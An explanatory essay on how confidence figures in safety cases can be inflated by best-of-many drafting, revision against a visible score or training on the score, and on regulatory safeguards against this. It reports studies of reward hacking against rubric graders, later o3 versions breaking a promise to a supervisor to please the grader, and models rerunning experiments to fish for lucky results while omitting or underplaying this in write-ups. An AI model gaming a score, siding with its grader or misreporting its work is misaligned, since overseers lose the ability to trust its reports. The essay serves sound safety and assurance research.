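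The model can also keep the safety case up to date. If the depot's owner changes the controller's software, someone has to find each claim and test result that the change affects. Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose a system for medical devices that would link every safety statement to its sources. When a requirement changes or a new complaint arrives, the system would propose updates for an expert to approve. They would treat any risk score from the model as a suggestion and record its assumptions. Their design has not been tested, but it addresses a weakness in most existing studies, which give the model a fixed description of the system.

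Cheaper safety cases could also keep useful products on sale and let small companies produce cases they would otherwise skip. In a survey that Gangopadhyay and colleagues cite, 91% of respondents named certification costs as a reason for withdrawing medical devices from the EU market.

Whether the depot benefits depends on what the owner asks the model to do. If the owner asks it to look for gaps, it might find that all the valve trials took place in summer, and the confidence figure would fall until somebody tested the valve in the cold. A model asked to raise the figure could instead use that finding to reword the claim so that it covers only warm weather.

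### Draft, score, revise, keep the best

A system that optimises the confidence figure needs only parts that already exist in some form:

1. A language model drafts a safety case from the available evidence.
2. A second model assigns a probability to each leaf, much as the panel of simulated experts did, and a program applies the propagation rule.
3. The first model sees the figure, and perhaps the probability for each claim, and revises the draft.
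4. The program repeats the process and submits the draft with the highest figure.

Nothing in these steps changes the tank.

The effect of the last step alone is easy to calculate. Suppose the evidence justifies log-odds of 2, or 88% confidence, and every draft describes the same system and evidence. Each draft's score has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds. The average score of the best of n drafts is then

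2 + mₙ,

where mₙ is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Number of drafts | Figure for the best draft | Chance that at least one reaches 95% | Chance that at least one reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 85% | 5% |
| 100 | 98.9% | nearly 100% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | nearly 100% | 99% |

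With 100 drafts, the reported doubt falls from 12% to about 1%, although nobody has learned anything new. A regulator who receives only the winning draft can't tell it from a first attempt.

The size of the effect depends on how much the errors vary between drafts. If half of the error variance is common to all drafts, perhaps because the scorer is too generous about fuel tanks in general, choosing among drafts has no effect on that half, and the highest-scoring of 100 drafts averages 97.7%. The common error still affects every score, and it is more likely to favour the drafter if similar models write and score the case.

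Selection does some good when the drafts differ in substance, for example because some include evidence that others omit. Suppose the confidence that the drafts justify also varies, with a standard deviation of half a unit. The draft with the highest reported confidence out of 100 then justifies 92.8% confidence on average, which is better than 88%, but its reported figure is 99.2%.

### Choosing, revising and training

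Choosing among finished drafts is the weakest form of optimisation, because each tenfold increase in the number of drafts raises the best score by less than the one before. It works even if the drafting model is given no information about the score.

Revising a draft against a visible score is much more efficient than choosing among complete drafts. Suppose a draft involves 20 separate choices, such as how to divide a claim or where to put a doubt. Each choice has three equally defensible options, and their effects on the score add up to the same one-unit error as before. The model scores its first draft, then tries the other two options for each choice in turn and keeps whichever scores highest. After 41 scores, the figure averages 99.7%. Generating complete drafts at random and keeping the best would take more than 7,000 drafts to do as well. A model that can read the propagation rule may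 not need to test options at all.

Both methods leave the model unchanged, so it goes back to writing as it did before if the owner stops showing it the score. Training on the score, by contrast, changes the model's dispositions. A model that has learned to put doubts where they lower the score least will tend to do so in every later case, including unscored ones that the owner wanted it to write honestly. The owner might not know about this habit, since no single draft would show it.

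An investigator can count the drafts or read the revisions, but these checks may not reveal a trained habit, because it is already present in the first draft.

### What happened when developers trained models on scores

The best-known early experiments, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used a large scoring model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When researchers optimised answers against a small scorer, the large scorer's rating first rose and then fell. Choosing the best of many answers produced this pattern with less change to the typical answer than training did, but answers with the same score from the small scorer got about the same rating from the large one under either method. The extra danger of training comes from how much further it can take the optimisation and from what the model carries over to other tasks.

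A successor explains why the scorer's own training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat optimisation as a choice among random draws guided by noisy comparisons, which is close to the calculation above. They prove that the real improvement can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K measures how far optimisation moves the outputs from what the model would normally produce, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of drafts. Once K passes the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimisation stops improving true quality and may reduce it. The same square-root pattern very closely fitted the results of the paper's experiments,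 which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

For safety cases, this suggests that a scorer trained on a few hundred expert comparisons could help choose among hundreds of drafts, but not millions. Doubling the possible improvement would require raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, from 300 to about 8 billion. Most safety cases are confidential and there are few experts, so a scorer would probably have little data to learn from.

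More recent experiments resemble the grading of safety cases more closely, because the grader works through a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A language model judged which criteria each answer met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models checked these judgements but was not used in training.

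| Grader used in training | Subject | Share of newly earned ticks that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The weaker grader is the same small model that Barrett and colleagues used for all 50 of their simulated experts. Its most common mistake was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer met only one part. At the depot, this would mean giving full credit for "the valve closes in warm and freezing weather" based on the summer trials alone.

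Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to checklists that mostly reward answers for including particular content. Safety-case checklists often do the same, with items such as whether a hazard analysis exists or whether each claim cites evidence.

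*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar divergence. On one set of research questions, the score given by a stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak while the training score kept rising. The paper argues that ordinary bias in the judge can't explain the fall, since a constant bias would shift all the scores equally.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

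score = true quality + bias + noise.

Scoring the same draft several times and averaging the results removes most of the noise, which would undo much of the gain from picking a draft that scored well by chance. Averaging does not remove the scorer's bias, such as a preference for long answers, and training can teach a model to exploit that bias every time.

### Models that side with their grader

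None of this shows whether a model learns to care about the grader itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and gave one copy of each version invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

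| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when that conflicted with its developer's wishes. The tendency also grew on average across 14 coding tests about style, though its strength varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

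These results come from coding tasks and from versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release, and none concerns safety cases. But they suggest that a drafting model with this tendency would write to get a high score whenever it believed a formula would be used to score the case, even if it was told to give a candid account. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model is hard to identify from its behaviour, because it acts just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

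### Write-ups that oversell the work

Models have also selected lucky results without telling anyone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol achieved about 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention, and Fable achieved none.

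Both models then reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would make their methods look better. Their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and that they can't tell how far the models meant to cheat.

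This is the best-of-many calculation in practice. The models had a score to raise, many chances to raise it by luck, and control over the write-up. A model that drafts a safety case is in the same position. People caught the problem because they had the full records and time to read them. An assessor who saw only the write-ups would have had little reason to suspect it.

*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for Sol acknowledges similar behaviour, including cases of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR had tried to estimate the length of task that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number reliable. If a safety case cited that test, the confidence in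 the leaf that relied on it would depend mostly on how someone had classified the cheating.

### When a model argues its own case

AI companies want to automate AI research, which could include writing the safety case for a new model. The most convenient choice for writing it might be the new model itself, which is likely to be the company's most capable.

A safety case that a model writes about itself is weak evidence that the model is safe. An unsafe model could probably write as convincing a case as an equally capable safe one, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and assessors should not count eloquence in the case's favour. The case can still be useful if it points to evidence that other people can check, such as test records that the model didn't produce and can't alter. It might also identify weaknesses that others would miss, since the model may be better than its developers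 at predicting its own mistakes.

The model's judgement may also be faulty without any intent to deceive. A blind spot from training, such as a failure to recognise some kinds of harmful request, could affect both the model's behaviour and its account of that behaviour.

Having the previous model write the safety case avoids some of these problems. It has been in use for longer, people know more about its faults, and the case is not for its own release. However, it may be less capable than the model it describes, and if the two had similar training, they may miss the same problems. The older model may also have learned to produce text that the same grader scores highly.

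Doubt can also build up over several generations. Suppose people check the first case thoroughly, and each approved model then judges the next. If each verdict has a 98% chance of being right when all the earlier ones were right, the chance that five in a row are right is about 90%, yet the figure in each case would still be 98%. An assessor would see the accumulated doubt only if every case included its author's reliability as a claim, with a probability based on the previous case's result.

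## Safeguards and what each one protects

A regulator can't stop developers from wanting a high confidence figure, but it can block some of the ways to get one. Nobody seems to have tested the available safeguards against people or AI systems that were trying to raise a figure. The case for them rests mostly on derivations, with a few studies of individual techniques. Each safeguard also has drawbacks, and most give a determined drafter something new to optimise for.

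### Objections before arithmetic

Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, an open defeater overrides all other support for a claim, so a drafter cannot offset a failure with favourable evidence. In the earlier X-ray machine example, another clean code inspection would not help the claim until someone explained the failed test.

Developers can clear a defeater by fixing the problem, by refuting the objection, or by accepting it as too small to matter. Fixing the problem usually takes the most work, so a drafter under pressure will prefer the other two. Reviewers can attack a weak refutation with a further defeater, but only if they read it. The software that Bloomfield and Rushby describe treats every step as sound until a reviewer objects, so a case that nobody has read looks the same as one that several experts accepted. A regulator could require a named reviewer to approve each step. At ten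 minutes a step, 1,000 steps would take one person about four weeks.

Language models can easily produce objections to a safety case, known as defeaters, but it is harder to tell whether they are any good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, July 2026) examined 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. They concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. One was that the collider relied entirely on a single system to detect beam loss.

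Two reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where, and why. They often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 56% of the defeaters, when chance would have produced 57%. Their best agreement on any part was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on defeaters that the reviewers mostly agreed on and tested it on the disputed ones. It averaged 0.84 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but only 0.43–0.69 against each reviewer alone. The higher score seems to count a match with either reviewer, which is easy when one has said 1 and the other 2. The classifier also gave the top score to 92% of the "what" and "why" parts in the test, while the reviewers gave it to 55% and 68%, so a developer who used it as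 a quality check would reject almost nothing.

The reviewers' scores are also a poor target, because they measure whether an objection is specific and reasonable, not whether it reveals a real flaw. Current models probably write better objections than GPT-4, which is several generations old. But they can also write hundreds that are easy to resolve, which makes the share of defeaters resolved even less informative than it was when people had to write them.

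A better measure would be how many known flaws a search finds. The regulator could plant ten flaws, such as a pipe missing from a drawing, in a copy of the depot's case without telling the searchers what they are. If the searchers found eight, they would probably have found most of the real flaws of the same kinds. But real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, and a developer could eventually train a model to find the kinds that the regulator tends to plant.

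### Reporting more than one number

The simplest change to the figure is to report the full range that the inputs allow under any dependence between them. For the depot's three sensor legs at 90% each, multiplying the doubts gives 99.9%, but the range is 90–100%. If approval depends on the lower end, the drafter gains nothing by adding a fourth leg at 90% or by asserting that the legs are independent.

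This is hard on honest developers. In the earlier calculation, where all three legs assumed clean fuel, the correct figure was 97.9%. A developer held to 90% would get no credit for the second and third legs, and so would have little reason to look for a different kind of evidence. The regulator could allow a narrower range if somebody has measured the dependence or found a good theory of it. For the software with testing at 95% and static analysis at 90%, evidence that the correlation lies between 0 and 0.1 would narrow the range from 95–100% to 98.8–99.5%.

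Ranges also don't prevent a drafter from improving the figure by restructuring the argument. If a top claim needs 110 subclaims, each at 99% confidence, its range runs from zero to 99%, so the drafter has a strong reason to merge the subclaims into a few broad ones.

Another option is to publish how far the figure falls when each input drops to a value that a sceptic could defend. This exposes a case that depends on one generous assumption, but it can miss small exaggerations spread across several inputs. The earlier team had an honest confidence of 97% in each of seven components but reported 99.3%. Correcting one component lowers the overall figure from 95% to 92.8%, which seems minor, but correcting all seven lowers it to 81%. The regulator should therefore vary the inputs together, especially those that come from the same people or equipment. It should also choose the sceptical values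 itself, because the drafter could otherwise make the case look robust by testing only tiny changes.

### The worst prior that fits

An assessor who combines test results with earlier beliefs normally has to specify a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed, so assessors pick a convenient curve, which can affect the result more than the tests do. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and a calculation finds which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

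Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to self-driving cars. They ask how many miles without a fatality would justify 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. In the example, a company aims to be 100 times safer, and an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that it has succeeded.

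The assessor hasn't said how the 90% divides among the rates that meet the goal, or how the other 10% divides among the rest. The worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the company's goal and the whole 10% just above the human rate. If the good cars were even better, or the bad ones even worse, a clean record would distinguish them more easily and confidence would rise faster. With this prior, the odds after n clean miles are approximately

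odds before × e^((p − ε)n),

where p is the human rate per mile and ε is the company's goal. The odds have to rise from 9 to 1 (90%) to 19 to 1 (95%), which takes 69 million miles.

| Confidence before road tests that the car meets the company's goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The first and third rows are Zhao and colleagues' results, and the other two follow from the same formula. A classical test, which uses no prior, needs 275 million miles.

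The method stops a drafter from choosing a flattering curve, but it makes the stated confidence an even more obvious target. Raising that confidence from 50% to 90% cuts the required driving by about 200 million miles, and at 95% the company needs no road tests. Someone other than the drafter should set the number, and it needs its own supporting argument.

Under this method, no amount of driving without failures can support a claim stricter than the company's original goal, because the assessor has said nothing about lower rates. Failures also greatly increase the mileage required. After 43 fatalities, showing a rate 20% better than human drivers' would take 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical test.

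Evidence from an old version gives only limited support to a new one. Suppose the first version of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles it needed, and the assessor is 99% sure that an update is no worse. The updated car still needs about 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the updated car needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. A developer that reuses safety evidence from its previous AI model faces a similar problem.

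Conservative assessment can require much more testing even when no test fails. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider an assessor who wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests. One who specifies only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates needs 46,861. With some sets of beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

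A "conservative" confidence figure is conservative only for a particular question, because the worst prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for one question to answer another gives results that are too optimistic. A reviewer who sees the word "conservative" may not check which question the drafter asked. Salako and Muhammad add that the standard calculation assumes independent tests, and that even slight correlation between test results can matter a great deal.

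Regulators can reduce the testing burden by approving a system in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this for aircraft, where the first approval needs to cover only a few aeroplanes for a few months, and each period without failures supports approval for the next. If the first confidence figure was too high, staged approval exposes fewer people to the mistake.

### Who sets the numbers and who sees them

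Many ways to raise a confidence figure depend on the drafter choosing the structure after seeing the evidence. The regulator could require the drafter to submit the top claim, subclaims, weights and propagation rules in advance, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial. The depot's owner could then no longer split the warm-weather claim into ten, or change "once in 1,000 demands" to "once in 50", after seeing the valve trials.

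Bloomfield and Rushby want large parts of an argument to come from reusable templates, ideally certified beforehand. This would also limit the drafter's choices, although a new kind of system may not fit any template.

Fixing the argument's structure early makes it harder to respond to surprises. If engineers discover a bypass pipe halfway through the assessment, the argument has to change. The regulator could allow amendments but require the developer to report the confidence figure under both the old and new structures, with an explanation. A developer could still run private tests before registering its plan and pick a top claim that suits the results, so the regulator should choose that claim itself.

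Independent assessors could set the leaf values, preferably before they see the developer's estimates. This is probably the most useful single change, because it removes the drafter's control over the numbers that are hardest to check. But it takes time from scarce experts, and it fails if the developer can shop around for lenient assessors, as sellers of securities did with rating agencies. The regulator should therefore assign the assessors, though the developer will still control much of the evidence they see.

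If assessing every leaf is too expensive, the regulator can recheck a random sample. Suppose a drafter inflates every leaf by half a unit of log-odds, which turns 97% into 98.2%, and honest assessors typically differ from the drafter's uninflated estimates by one unit in either direction. Rechecking ten leaves from one case won't reliably reveal the bias, because the average difference would vary by about 0.3 through chance alone. Rechecking 200 leaves across many of the developer's cases reduces that variation to 0.07, so a bias of 0.5 stands out. Random checks are better at identifying a developer that habitually exaggerates than at identifying a single bad case. They work only if the assessors don't share the developer's bias.

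The regulator could also keep the figure from the drafter, so that the drafter could not revise the case to raise it or submit whichever of 100 drafts happened to score highest. But a visible figure helps engineers find weak points, as the 92% for the test oracle did in Bloomfield and Rushby's software example. Hiding only the total would not work, because anyone with the leaf values and the published rules can calculate it.

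A better compromise is to use two panels of assessors. The first gives the drafter detailed feedback, and the second calculates the figure for approval without showing its leaf values. In the earlier example, where the evidence justified 88%, the best of 100 drafts scored 98.9% on average. If the panels' errors are independent, the second panel will give that draft about 88%, because the luck that raised its first score doesn't carry over. If the panels share half of their error variance, the second will give it about 96%. The panels should therefore differ as much as possible, and two copies of the same language model would be a poor choice.

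This protection weakens with use. A developer that submits many cases will learn what the second panel tends to reward, even if it sees only approvals and rejections. The regulator should change the panel's members from time to time, and developers should never train a drafting model on the panel's results.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In a machine-checked proof, a computer program verifies that every step follows from the ones before, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive they are. This is a major advantage when an AI system does the drafting, because an untrustworthy model's proof is as good as anyone else's if it passes the check.

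Such proofs have long been too expensive for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. Language models that write proofs could make them much cheaper. A failed proof can also expose a bug, and fixing the bug improves both the software and the evidence.

A proved property can be very narrow. For example, a proof about the depot's controller might show that its software cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof would not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, such as sending the order to close too late.

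Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones's point that mathematics can show that a program satisfies a formal specification, but not that the specification "actually does something useful". At the depot, for example, someone could prove that the controller orders the valve to close whenever the sensor reports a nearly full tank. The tank could still overflow because of sludge on the sensor or fuel from the bypass pipe.

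Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence that the controller's code meets its specification and 90% confidence that the specification is right. Multiplying the two gives 85.5%. A proof might raise the first number to 99.9% and the product to 89.9%, but no proof about the code can raise the product above 90%. Most of the remaining doubt would then be about the specification, which is a good reason to work on it next.

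A drafter can exploit proofs by choosing properties that are easy to prove, or by weakening a specification until the proof succeeds. The number of proved properties would then become another figure to inflate. The regulator should ask which hazards each property rules out, and have someone other than the drafter approve the specification.

### Choosing among the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Main cost | How a drafter might respond |
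|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness review and defeaters | Good evidence hiding a failure | Expert reading time | Answer easy objections and call hard ones negligible |
| Range instead of one figure | Unearned credit for independence | Little credit for real diversity | Merge claims |
| Published sensitivity | Reliance on one generous input | More results to interpret | Exaggerate many inputs slightly |
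| Conservative Bayesian inference | A flattering prior | Often much more testing | Claim more confidence before testing |
| Structure fixed in advance | Rearranging the argument to suit the results | Slower response to surprises | Test privately first |
| Independent leaf values | Rounding up | Scarce experts | Control what the experts see |
| Random rechecks | Habitual exaggeration | Many cases needed | Exaggerate only in the most valuable cases |
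| Separate panel for approval | Selecting lucky drafts | A second set of assessors | Learn the panel's preferences |
| Machine-checked proof | Faulty reasoning about code | A formal specification | Prove something easier |

A regulator with a small budget should probably start by choosing the top claim and appointing the people who set the leaf values. Those two steps remove more of the drafter's discretion than any new formula would. They do little about hazards nobody has thought of, so the search for defeaters should come next.

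### Four tests for a confidence method

Graydon and Holloway suggest three ways to test whether a method measures confidence at all:

- **Repeatability.** Different analysts who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results.
- **Insensitivity to irrelevant variation.** Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results.
- **Predictive power.** Systems with higher figures should have fewer accidents and incidents.

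Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always returns "medium" would pass the first test. It would also pass the second, so the third is essential. Accidents are too rare to give quick results, so researchers could start with individual claims that can be checked sooner, such as whether a new valve meets its stated failure rate in its first two years.

There is little evidence even for repeatability. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. The method's predictions differed from the students' judgements by about as much, even though the researchers tested the method on the same data they had used to set it up. For another method, researchers surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed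 that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it does.

None of the three tests involves anyone with a reason to cheat. A fourth could pay teams to raise the confidence figure for a system they cannot change. Researchers would prepare two versions of a fuel depot, identical except that one has a bypass pipe, which appears on an old drawing among hundreds of documents. Each team would write a safety case for one version. Half the teams would receive a flat fee, and the other half would earn more for a higher figure.

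If the paid teams report higher figures, they may have worked harder and made better use of the evidence. Comparing the figures for the two depots helps to distinguish this from inflation. Suppose the flat-fee teams average 90% for the sound depot and 70% for the flawed one, while the paid teams average 96% for both. The payment would then have stopped the figure from distinguishing the sound depot from the flawed one.

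If teams' figures have a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds, the experiment would need only about 17 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of one unit, such as from 88% to 95%. Detecting a change in the gap between the two depots would take more teams. AI drafters could repeat the test thousands of times with one safeguard switched on at a time. This would show how much inflation each safeguard prevents and whether drafters find a way round it.

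A prize of a few thousand dollars is a much weaker incentive than permission to sell a product, so a company might still succeed in inflating the figure even if the paid teams failed. If the teams managed it within a week, regulators would have good reason not to base approval on that method.
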